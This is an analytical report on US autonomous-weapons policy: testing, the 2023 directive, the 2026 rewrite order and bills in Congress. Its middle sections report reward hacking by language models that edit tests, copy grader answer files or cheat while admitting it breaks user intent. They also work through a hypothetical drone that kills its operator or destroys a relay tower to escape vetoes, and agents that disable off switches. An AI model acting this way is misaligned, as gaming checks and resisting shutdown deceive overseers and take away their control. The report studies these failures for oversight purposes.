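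A hazard analysis starts with a harm and works backwards to its causes. For the warship's gun, the harm might be "the gun fires on a friendly boat". Analysts would list causes such as a worn radar part, a coding error and a mistyped threshold, then ask whether the gun could do this with everything working. This would lead them to consider friendly boats that travel faster than 30 knots. The standard defines a mishap as unintentional death, injury or damage, whether or not the system departed from its design, so the shot at the boat travelling at 36 knots counts as a mishap even if the directive's word "failure" is read narrowly.

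The analysts then rate how severe and how likely each hazard is. A shot that kills a rescue crew belongs in the worst of four severity categories, "catastrophic". The standard also ranks the remedies. Engineers should design the hazard out if they can. Otherwise they should, in order of preference, change the design to reduce it, add safety features, or add warnings. Procedures and training, such as telling the sailor to watch out for lifeboats, are the cheapest remedy but the weakest acceptable one, so they come last.

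For software, the standard considers both how much control the program has and how bad the result could be, which suits autonomous weapons well. It requires the most rigorous analysis and testing for a program that can cause harm with no chance for anyone to intervene.

Hazard analysis is probably the best tool in either text for finding a bad rule in an exempt weapon, but it depends on the analysts' imagination. Analysts may also concentrate on accidents that hurt the weapon's own crew, the usual subject of safety engineering, and leave the choice of targets to the people who wrote the requirements. The directive doesn't tell analysts to include the choice of targets.

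### Who does the testing

The 2023 directive assigns much of this work to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the officials who buy them. The director oversees standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for major programmes, sets standards for collecting data after fielding, and decides when a new operating state needs testing. The office's staff are also the people most likely to ask whether a weapon does what troops need, since operational testing is meant to find that out.

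Since reissuing the directive, the department has published more specific guidance in a December 2024 manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. But Colonel James Valpiani, who led the Test Pilot School, said in 2024 that there was no civil or military pathway to certify machine-learning software for flight-critical aircraft systems, partly because people can't fully understand how it reaches its decisions.

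In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the test office by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found work that was redundant or not required by law, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that such a small team might not be able to oversee important programmes properly.

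Some duplication is plausible, because the armed services run their own operational tests and the office mostly supervises them. But a service that wrote a weapon's requirements is likely to grade the weapon by those requirements. An independent tester is more likely to include a situation they omit, such as a lifeboat in the target area, and that requires staff with time to study each weapon. The cut left the office with 46 people to carry out the same duties under the 2023 directive.

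## The simulated drone story and experiments on misspecified objectives

In May 2023, an American officer who oversaw tests of military AI described a simulation in which a drone killed its own operator to score more points. Nobody had run that simulation, but the story involves a specification error that researchers have produced many times in harmless systems. They call it *specification gaming* when a system scores well while defeating the purpose of its objective, and often *reward hacking* when it exploits the scoring itself.

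### What Hamilton said

Colonel Tucker Hamilton was the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He had helped develop the system that takes control of an F-16 when it is about to hit the ground, and was working on flight tests of F-16s that dogfight by themselves. He gave his talk at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23–24 May.

*Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, by Robinson and Bridgewater, reports the talk for the society. In Hamilton's account, a simulated drone had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator made the final decision on each one. The drone earned points for destroying sites, and it killed the operator because the operator's refusals kept it from earning them. The team then trained it to lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's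 orders instead.

The write-up spread quickly online, and the Air Force denied the story. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) quotes spokesperson Ann Stefanek as saying the service had conducted no such simulations and the remarks were "taken out of context". Hamilton told the society that he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment. "We've never run that experiment," he said, adding that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. He said the idea came from outside the military, but Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) had no details of its origin.

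"Taken out of context" is generous, because Hamilton said "We were training it in simulation". The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was a Thought Experiment* also noted that headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Eglin, the Florida base where he worked. But Hamilton would probably have known about such a test, and he said the Air Force had never tested an armed AI this way, in reality or in simulation. His withdrawn remark is the only evidence against that correction.

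The story also doesn't explain how killing the operator would help the drone. If the drone needs a "go" before it can fire, it can't fire at anything once the operator is dead, so the killing would raise its score only if the simulation treated the lack of an answer as permission. The simulation's designers would also have had to make the operator and the tower possible targets, and let the drone keep scoring after it hit them. The defence and AI experts interviewed for the BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* were very sceptical of the story before Hamilton corrected himself.

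A drone could learn to attack its operator without understanding why this raised its score. Reinforcement learning favours whatever scored well. If a stray missile hit the operator in one of a million simulated missions, and the drone then scored unusually well, training could make such a strike more likely. In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* (2023), Scharre made the related point that surprising behaviour more often comes from an agent that takes its directions literally or finds a flaw in its scoring, and rarely from one that understands its situation and turns on its controller. One example is a program that learned to pause Tetris before the last brick fell so that it would never lose.

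### Why a veto costs points

Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each site it destroys, the operator vetoes 40 percent of sites, and silence counts as permission. If the drone obeys, its expected score is 0.6 × 10 = 6 points per site. Removing the veto raises this to 10, an expected gain of 4n points over n sites.

Suppose the engineers deduct 100 points for killing the operator. In a mission with 20 sites, obeying scores 120 and killing the operator scores 200 − 100 = 100, so the penalty works. But destroying the tower still scores 200. If the engineers also deduct 100 points for destroying the tower, the drone can still score 200 by flying out of radio range or firing before the operator has time to answer. The engineers have to anticipate every such route, because training could find any one they miss.

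The penalty also has to grow with the number of sites. With 30 sites, a 100-point penalty is too small, because the drone scores 300 − 100 = 200 by killing the operator and only 180 by obeying.

Changing the rule that makes a veto lower the drone's score works better. The table lists the expected points per site under four scoring rules, before subtracting any points lost for attacking the operator or the tower.

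| Scoring rule | Drone obeys | Drone removes the veto | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points for any destroyed site | 6 | 10 | It pays to remove the veto |
| 10 points only if the operator approved the strike | 6 | 0 | It pays to win more approvals |
| 10 points for a destroyed site and 10 for obeying a veto | 10 | 10 | It can pay to provoke vetoes |
| 10 points for a site that should be destroyed, minus 20 for one that should be spared | 6 | −2 | Someone has to label the sites correctly |

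Under the second rule, the drone has no reason to attack the operator, because a dead operator can't approve anything. But if it could raise the approval rate from 60 to 80 percent by showing the operator only the most incriminating images, it would earn 8 points per site instead of 6.

The third rule compensates the drone for each veto, an idea that *Enter the Matrix* (2017) discusses for agents with an off switch. The drone no longer gains by removing the veto, and if doing so has any downside, such as wasting a missile, it does better to obey. But if missiles miss a fifth of the time, an approved site is worth 8 points on average and a vetoed one 10, so the drone does best by proposing sites the operator will refuse.

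The last rule is the most promising, because the drone loses points for hitting the wrong site whether or not the operator objected, so the operator's "no" becomes useful information. Even a one-point deduction would be enough, since removing the veto would then score 5.6 instead of 6. But engineers would have to decide, for every site in the simulation, whether a commander would want to spare it. If they forget that some missile sites are next to hospitals, the objective will be misspecified again.

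The closest real experiment to the drone story is the "off-switch environment" in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), in which an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal. One square may freeze the agent, much as a person might switch it off. The agent can press a button to disable the freezing, but this makes its route longer. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the chance of freezing is 50 percent, and the agent scores 42 on the short route if nothing stops it and 38 if it goes to the button first. If a frozen agent scores nothing, the short route averages 21 points, so the agent scores more on average by disabling the switch.

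### Boats, claws and traffic

Researchers were collecting accidental cases long before Hamilton's talk. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes a boat in a racing game that circled to collect power-ups instead of finishing the race. A simulated claw meant to grab a ball learned to hover in front of it, which fooled the human observer into thinking it had grabbed the ball. In both cases, the designers had chosen a measure that normally goes along with what they wanted, but training produced behavior that met the measure without achieving the goal.

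In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed scoring rules for four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin doses and a video game. They trained agents on each flawed rule and then graded them by the intended one. In five of the nine cases, the score on the intended rule fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those the fall was sudden.

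In one traffic simulation, the agent was meant to keep journeys short but was scored on the average speed of all the cars. Small models let their car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the others slightly. Larger models stopped it on the slip road and never let it merge, which can raise the average speed. For example, if merging would slow all 20 cars to 50 miles an hour, but keeping one car stopped lets the other 19 do 60, stopping it raises the average from 50 to 57, even though that car never finishes its journey.

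The small and large models had the same scoring rule. A weapon with a flawed objective could likewise perform well in tests of a less capable version, then go wrong after an upgrade that leaves the objective unchanged. The directive's retesting after software changes might not catch this, because testers who check only whether the upgraded system scores higher would mistake the stopped car for an improvement.

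### Reward hacking in frontier models

Today's most capable language models also exploit misspecified objectives, mostly in programming tasks. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might imply that the right answer is 2 while a test required 3. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, and to stop and report any faulty test, so a model that passed the altered tests had cheated.

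OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of one set of tasks from real software projects, but on only 2.9 percent of a comparable set of short puzzles. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the answer it required, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

Models also take shortcuts outside programming. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings, five of which involved no programming. In one, a model had to record sales on the last day of the quarter. Its valid sales fell short of its quota, but its e-mails included invalid ones it could record, such as a colleague's sale. Every frontier model they tested gamed its specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of models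 before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and this training raised the rate of gaming by 32 to 170 percent.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models longer tasks that they could complete honestly. One task was to find certain entries in a large log file. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found an answer file meant for the grader and copied it. The models' exploit rates ranged from 0 to 13.9 percent. Each model had at most 75 runs, so a model with no observed exploits could still have a true rate of about 4 percent. Some models that rarely cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

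Several changes reduced the cheating, some much more than others.

| Change | Source | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions, short puzzles (GPT-5) | Zhong and colleagues | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions, real software projects (GPT-5) | Zhong and colleagues | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and call a human (GPT-5) | Zhong and colleagues | 54% | 9% |
| Blocking access to shortcuts (several models) | Thaman | about 6.5% | about 0.8% |

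The rates in the last row follow from Thaman's finding that blocking shortcuts cut exploits by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7 percent, without making the models worse at the tasks. The option to call a human had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 than on GPT-5.

General instructions to be honest are weaker than specific ones. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that o3 planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs on one task, and that adding "Please do not cheat" left the figure unchanged. The strict instructions in *ImpossibleBench* probably worked better on puzzles because they specified exactly what the model should do with a faulty test. But as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out, nobody can write such a specific instruction about an exploit they haven't thought of. The engineers in the drone story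 had the same problem, because they had not foreseen that the drone would attack the tower.

METR also asked o3 ten times, after one of these plans, whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. A system that can describe what its users want and still do something else is a harder problem than the boat in the racing game, which had no concept of a race, because explaining the goal more clearly may not fix it. Newer models still behave this way. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every model tested went looking for the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems.

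### What carries over to weapons

These percentages don't measure how often a drone would attack its operator. The language models could often read, and sometimes edit, the tests that graded them, whereas a weapon normally has no running score on the battlefield and acts on what it learned in training. In *ImpossibleBench*, the models could pass only by cheating, but a drone that obeys a veto can still complete much of its mission. A language model with a computer also has thousands of possible actions, while a missile seeker can do little except steer towards something.

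Not all of the differences between the experiments and weapons make weapons safer. Nobody can undo an attack the way a programmer can delete bad code and run the task again. METR called the cheating it saw relatively benign, partly because the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. But if a drone destroys a site the operator wanted to spare, its report may still look like a success.

The experiments' remedies apply to weapons better than their rates do. Blocking access to a shortcut is like building a drone that physically can't release a missile at its own control station. The War Zone asked why the engineers in Hamilton's scenario had deducted points for attacking friendly forces instead of preventing such attacks, for example with geographic limits. The option to call a human resembles the directive's rule that a weapon must end an engagement or ask its operator if it can't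 stay within the intended limits. But GPT-5 could detect that its instructions and tests disagreed, whereas the warship's gun has only its speed rule and so has no contradiction to report.

### The story under the 2023 text

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that the directive's review process "would have caught anything like this". But the drone might never have been reviewed, because a drone whose operator approves each target is semi-autonomous and so normally exempt.

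If silence counts as permission, the drone can attack without the operator and fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. The rule that lets the drone raise its score by killing the operator should therefore also trigger a review. But the exemption depends on intended use, so a programme office that expected an operator to answer every time could honestly record the drone as exempt, and no senior official would ask what happens when the operator doesn't answer.

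Suppose the drone did go to review. Before formal development, officials must verify that its "target selection and engagement logic" accounts for risks to non-targets, and this is the criterion most likely to expose the problem. They couldn't read the logic of a trained network, and the training might not have started. But they could ask for the planned scoring rule and work out how many points the drone would get when the operator says no, which takes one line of arithmetic. The criterion on human judgment should also lead them to ask whether the drone would treat silence from the operator as permission to attack.

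The attack would clearly be an unintended engagement. Nobody meant the operator or the tower to be a target, and the operator had specifically vetoed the sites. It is also a failure on the broad reading of "failure", because the drone did something the people responsible didn't want.

The narrow reading counts only departures from the design, so whether the drone failed depends on what the design is. If it is the scoring rule, the drone performed as designed. If it is the requirement that an operator approve each strike, the drone departed from it, and the lost veto is a "loss of intended functionality". It seems better to treat the requirement as the design, because it describes the behaviour engineers want, and the scoring rule is only their means of producing it. This makes Hamilton's drone an easier case for the directive than the gun, whose only written requirement was the bad one. Testers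 would need to check the drone against the approval requirement to find the failure, because its score alone would look excellent.

Testing may be a more dependable safeguard than the review, because the required analysis of emergent behaviour covers even weapons that skip the review. Testers could find the behaviour in the drone story only if their simulation included the operator, the tower and the radio link as well as the missile sites, and let the drone damage all of them.

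### Would an off switch help?

The ability to switch a weapon off, which the 2023 text requires, wouldn't necessarily have saved the operator in Hamilton's story. An ordinary off switch would lose the drone points just as a no-go decision did, so the drone would have the same reason to prevent its use. It could do that by killing the operator or, if the switch's signal went through the tower, by destroying the tower.

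*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) says that a kill switch is technically easy to install, but that it is hard to train an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it. According to *Enter the Matrix*, hiding the switch isn't reliable because a sophisticated agent may infer that it exists from other observations.

A switch works much better if the weapon stays locked by default. For example, a separate computer on the drone could release a missile only after receiving a coded approval for that particular target. Killing the operator or cutting the link would then leave the drone unable to fire its missiles. Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering, told the BBC that aircraft designers always include a second computer, programmed in the old-fashioned way, which "can pull the plug" if the first does something strange. The lock protects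 against the drone's learned behaviour provided that the drone can't alter the second computer or forge the code, but it gives no protection if the operator approves the wrong site.

A weapon that stays locked until an operator approves an attack is also useless when an enemy jams the communications link. If designers let the drone attack without approval when it is jammed, they restore the rule that no reply from the operator counts as permission.

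### Weapons without open-ended objectives

A sceptic could object that the drone story and the experiments have little to do with real weapons. The Patriot follows written criteria, and a tank-hunting drone can use a classifier trained on labelled pictures. Neither collects points for destroying things or searches for ways to earn more. The objection is largely right about the killing of the operator, since a classifier that labels images cannot plan an attack on a radio tower. It is weaker for agents trained to fly and fight by maximising a score, like the winner of AlphaDogfight, though people still chose the agents' targets.

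Classifiers can also learn the wrong thing, even though they don't plan. Rogero describes a study in which models learned to detect pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital had taken the X-ray, because some hospitals had more cases. The models did much worse on X-rays from unfamiliar hospitals. A program trained on images in which every fast boat is an attacker runs the same risk.

Target criteria can be wrong even in systems that don't learn, as the 30-knot rule and the Patriot's missile criteria were. In both cases, as in Hamilton's story, the machine followed a measure that differed from what its users wanted.

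Learning changes how often the difference between the objective and the commander's wishes matters. The gun follows a fixed rule and fires on a rescue boat only when a fast one passes, so its error rate depends on the traffic in the strait. An agent trained to maximise a score tends to find the cases where the score and the commander's wishes differ, and to return to them because they raise its score. A mistake that would affect one target in a thousand under a fixed rule could become the agent's normal behaviour.

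## The 2026 order to rewrite the directive and the bills in Congress

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Department of Defense to rewrite Directive 3000.09. The order appears in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and requires a review of it every year.

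The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December there seemed to be no public report of a new text or of a decision to delay one, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

The department is more likely to have quietly delayed the rewrite than to have quietly issued it. The 90 days contained about 62 working days, while department rules normally allot at least 160 for a full reissue. The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that the directive is unchanged, because the department could sign a new text without publicising it. Officials have also said little about how they apply the existing one, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The defence committees may know more, since the department must notify them of any change.

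The memorandum gives the drafters little guidance on human judgment. It directs national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to test AI rigorously. The updated directive must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", which the memorandum defines as a succession of individuals who exercise authority. This definition implies that people give the orders, but a person can order an attack without knowing how the weapon will choose its targets. The phrase "human judgment" doesn't appear in the memorandum, and the drafters could probably keep or cut the 2023 wording without contradicting the president.

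### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The June order followed a dispute over who may set limits on military AI. In a memorandum on 9 January, Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes another line from the memorandum: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

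*Alignment* usually means the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it, so imperfect alignment includes specification errors. Accepting some of that risk can be reasonable. If a new defensive gun would stop one attack a month, spending six months looking for bad rules would let six attacks through, and the search might find nothing. But some checks are much quicker. Testing the gun by sending a lifeboat past it at 36 knots takes an afternoon, and a programme manager could use a general preference for speed as an excuse to skip that too.

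The AI company Anthropic had a contract with the department but refused to let it use Anthropic's products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. The department rejected those limits on 27 February, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic in February and March.

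Anthropic's limit was stricter than the directive, which allows autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved and lets some be used without that approval. The best argument for the department's position is that an elected government should decide which lawful weapons its forces use, and that troops shouldn't depend on a supplier's permission during a war. The best argument for a supplier's limits is that the supplier may know better than anyone how its model fails. These arguments are partly compatible. A company may well be the first to learn that its model confuses lifeboats with attack boats, but that doesn't give it any special authority to decide how many such errors a navy should accept.

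Human Rights Watch also read the January memorandum as apparently removing the requirement for human judgment. That seems doubtful. A secretary can override a directive by memorandum, but the president's June order treated the directive as a policy that needed updating, and the Arms Control Association wrote that summer that the requirement was "already established" in it. The association's own reading is more modest and easier to defend. It took the January memorandum to imply a reassessment of earlier restraints.

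### Citing a policy the other side can rewrite

A company that gives up its own limits might instead ask for a contract that cites the directive. This affects several suppliers, because in May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The value of such a clause depends on its wording, as four hypothetical versions show.

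| What the contract allows | If the department relaxes the directive | If the deputy secretary waives a senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | No change, since the directive is policy and not law | No change |
| Any use that follows the directive "as amended" | The limit loosens too | The waived weapon complies |
| Any use that follows the text of 25 January 2023 | The limit stays | The waived weapon complies, because that text permits waivers |
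| No use in fully autonomous weapons | The limit stays | The limit stays |

A contract that cites the directive "as amended" gives a company very little protection, because the department can change its own obligations by signing a new text. Citing the 2023 text protects the company more, because the department would have to renegotiate, end or break the contract to depart from that text. But the contract would also keep the 2023 text's weaknesses. If the rewrite adds a check of target criteria before fielding, the contract won't require that check.

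The company would also have to find out about a breach, which is hard when the system runs on a classified network. Even if it did, it couldn't switch the system off, because the June memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. It also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. A company with a dated clause could complain, and perhaps sue, but it might lose its contract.

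The same part of the memorandum bars companies from making material changes to a system without the government's knowledge and approval. For example, a supplier that discovered its classifier treats every fast boat as hostile couldn't correct it until an official agreed. This rule protects crews from untested changes, which matters because a hasty precaution contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown. But the classifier would stay in use while the supplier waited, and the memorandum sets no deadline for a decision.

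### Reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability

The White House memorandum requires that AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and defines each quality. The definitions are easy to compare when applied to the warship's gun, which fires on any boat above 30 knots, although the gun isn't AI.

| Quality | Meaning in the memorandum | Does the gun have it? | Would it expose the bad rule? |
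|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Yes, if it fires at every boat above 30 knots | No |
| Robustness | Maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, even outside intended conditions | Yes, if it does the same in fog and heavy seas | Depends on how testers measure performance |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | Yes, if the crew can reset the threshold | No |
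| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and correct it as needed | Yes, if someone reviews what it hits and can change the rule | Yes, though often only after a shot |

Controllability is the most relevant to specification errors because it includes monitoring outcomes. Monitoring only the gun's operation would show an accurate speed reading and a correct comparison with 30, but not the damaged lifeboat. The definition leaves people to judge when a correction is needed.

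Steerability matters more for systems that learn. Engineers might give a drone the right objective and find that training has taught it to pursue a different one, as happened with the language models that could describe what their users wanted and cheated anyway. Better steerability would help with that problem, but it would not correct a bad objective, and a drone that pursues a bad objective more faithfully is more dangerous.

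Robustness is the hardest to judge, and the memorandum doesn't specify how to measure it. In 2003, Patriot's software may have made no more errors per friendly flight than it had before, yet only a very small share of its missile alarms may have been real.

The memorandum's testing provisions don't fill the gap. They call for testing, evaluation, validation and verification to protect confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. A weapon with the wrong target criteria can do well on all of these. The memorandum also gave the secretary and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods. It doesn't define validation, so those methods could repeat a flaw in the 2023 text, which calls for checking AI against its design requirements but not for checking the requirements themselves.

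### Gallego's questions

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rushed update could endanger American troops, allies and civilians. He requested answers to six questions by 26 June. He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, how it would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether the department briefed those countries on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory. He also asked whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had its own staff for analysing civilian harm.

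The question about friendly fire covers autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and programs that only recommend targets. Its scope is broader than that of the senior review, and would include both the battery that shot down the Tornado and software that the directive probably excludes.

Gallego also raised the possibility that an enemy would deliberately cause an incident to make an ally close its bases or airspace to American forces. Specification errors make this easier. An enemy who knew about the 30-knot rule could broadcast a false distress call near the warship and wait for a lifeboat to race past. The gun's encryption and anti-tamper seals wouldn't stop this, because the enemy wouldn't need to hack anything.

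On the narrow reading, a shot at a lifeboat answering a real call would not involve a failure, but a shot at one lured out by a fake call arguably would, because the directive lists enemy countermeasures among the causes of failure.

### The Coons-Reed bill

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* three days after the president's order. The bill would write much of the directive's 2023 text into law, so the department could no longer drop those requirements on its own. Its stated policy is still to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence" as far as practicable, with continuous human oversight.

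| Subject | 2023 text | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews a weapon | Three officials approve it, twice | The under secretary for research verifies it twice, consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs the second time |
| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| How long it lasts | Until a substantial change | Three years |
| Waivers | The deputy secretary can waive the senior review | No general waiver, but the under secretary can waive an updated legal review |
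| Supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks | Skip the senior review if they defend crewed platforms or bases | Skip the review and the bill's testing rules, whatever they defend |

The bill is stronger on waivers and on timing. Its requirements would apply before prototyping, so they would cover experimental drones that the directive doesn't cover until later. The three-year limit would also help with criteria that go out of date. If officials approved the loitering munition to hunt T-72s, they would have to review that approval three years later, by which time an ally might have acquired some. But a "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon would also count as verified, and the bill doesn't explain how similar it must be.

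The review would have fewer safeguards. Under the directive, any of three officials can block a weapon, but the bill would give the decision to one. That official also oversees research and engineering, and so may be the most eager to see new technology succeed.

The bill defines "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the directive never has, but the definition only rates a weapon's danger and doesn't specify what a commander or operator has to know or decide. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to human life if it fails "to act as designed", and a Level 2 weapon poses a moderate to high risk.

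The ratings also leave out specification errors. Suppose engineers add a lock that disables the warship's gun whenever the computer detects a fault. If the lock works well, departures from the gun's design pose little risk, so the gun could qualify for Level 1. It would still fire on a rescue boat at 36 knots, because it would be acting as designed. The mistaken rating would have few consequences for now, since the bill attaches no separate duties to the two levels for weapons. But the department might later use a weapon's level to decide how much testing or supervision it needs.

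Another part of the bill comes closer to the broad reading of failure. Before a system is fielded, the under secretary must verify that someone is monitoring for changes that could stop it from acting "consistent with the intent for the system". The arrival of new ferries that travel at 35 knots would be such a change, even though the gun would still work as designed. If the two levels used the same wording about intent, they would cover the rescue boat too. The bill also keeps the check on whether target-selection logic accounts for risks to non-targets, but again only at the first review.

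The exemptions are the bill's biggest weakness for a weapon like the gun. The bill exempts supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks from the general policy and the review if they target only materiel. Its testing rules don't apply to those defences either, because they cover only systems under the general policy. Under the directive, exempt weapons don't need the senior review but still need realistic testing. The testing requirement for the gun, and for a Patriot in automatic mode, would therefore still depend on a policy that the department can rewrite. The bill's separate ban on using lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still cover both weapons.

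The secretary could also exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors after finding it safer and more reliable than a supervised alternative, but would have to notify the defence committees, any one of which could object within 30 days. The comparison is sensible in principle, since the crew of the Vincennes misread correct data, but it needs a good standard. If testers compare the two weapons by how consistently they apply the 30-knot rule, the unsupervised gun will score higher, because a sailor supervising the other gun will sometimes override the rule to spare a lifeboat.

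### Targeting records and near misses

The Senate Armed Services Committee put most of the Coons-Reed text into its draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027, along with parts of Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), this is the first time the committee has tried to regulate the field. The draft's requirements for covered systems, according to the Arms Control Association, include human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

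Such records wouldn't prevent the first mistaken shot, but they could reveal its cause. If the gun's log shows a speed of 36 knots, a threshold of 30 and a decision to fire, investigators know that replacing the radar won't help. If it shows 34 knots for a boat doing 18, they know to examine the radar. More detailed public records might have settled whether the Patriot that destroyed the F/A-18 had misclassified the jet or fired at a false track. The draft would need to require records of both the criteria and the readings, and "logic" presumably covers both.

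The committee's draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Because unintended behaviour is listed separately from failures, a programme office couldn't leave out the 36-knot case by arguing that nothing had failed. Near misses are worth recording because they are more common than deaths and a single crew may see too few to recognise a pattern.

Suppose a navy has 50 of these guns, and each selects a fast rescue boat about once every 250 days, but the sailor stops it in time. Over a 180-day deployment, a crew has a 49 percent chance of never seeing this happen, and a crew that sees it once may think it was bad luck. But the repository would receive about 36 reports from the 50 ships, all involving boats on rescue calls, and an analyst would almost certainly notice the connection. Patriot sites weren't sharing their anomalies in this way in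 2003.

The repository works only if crews recognise near misses and report them. A sailor who approves a shot at what looks like an attacker will not file a report, and one who stops the gun may not either if the report could lead to blame.

The draft would rely heavily on the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure that systems work as anticipated under realistic conditions. The department has already halved the office's staff, and its latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

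### The House version and the bills' progress

The House Armed Services Committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, which would have to update its own policy while considering many of the issues in the Senate draft. The committee also proposes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Leaving the policy to the department is more flexible, since Congress wouldn't have to amend a law whenever technology changed. But the department could comply by issuing a vague policy, or issue a strict one and relax it a year later.

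The House version goes further on scope. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that it would have the department extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". The directive could then cover the program that recommends a school as a target, which it probably excludes today.

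Senator Adam Schiff introduced another bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 8 June. It would set design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Including both makes sense for specification errors, because a person who approves each shot can still rely on a label that comes from bad criteria, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado.

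Both committees approved their defence bills in June, by 44 votes to 12 in the House and 18 to 9 in the Senate, according to MeriTalk. On 14 July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 to end debate on whether to take up its bill, short of the 60 votes needed, as recorded in LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). On 27 July, senators were still considering whether to take up the bill.

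It isn't clear how much further the bill had moved by early December. The Senate draft called for a command for robotics and autonomous systems, and the department was planning an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that on 30 November the command's organisers were still preparing for the possibility that Congress wouldn't pass the legislation they wanted. This suggests the defence bill was unsettled, though the organisers may have wanted powers that were never in it. None of these proposals binds the department until both chambers pass the same text and it becomes law.

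### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

CSIS argues that the rewrite should cover the AI-enabled kill chain as well as drones and missiles. This kill chain is the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when and what to strike, and CSIS considers it a weapon system in itself. CSIS wants a new definition that includes it, and wants regulations, military doctrine and training changed to match.

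One reason to examine the whole chain is that an error can arise between two programs that each work correctly. Suppose a detection program flags every boat above 30 knots for an analyst to check. Its designers set the threshold low on purpose because an unnecessary check does little harm. Another company's program collects the flags, treats each one as a suspected attacker and sends the location to a gun crew. Each program meets its own specification, so testers who examine them separately will pass both. But the crew may fire on a rescue boat that the first program flagged only for a check. A test of the whole chain that included a rescue boat could find this error.

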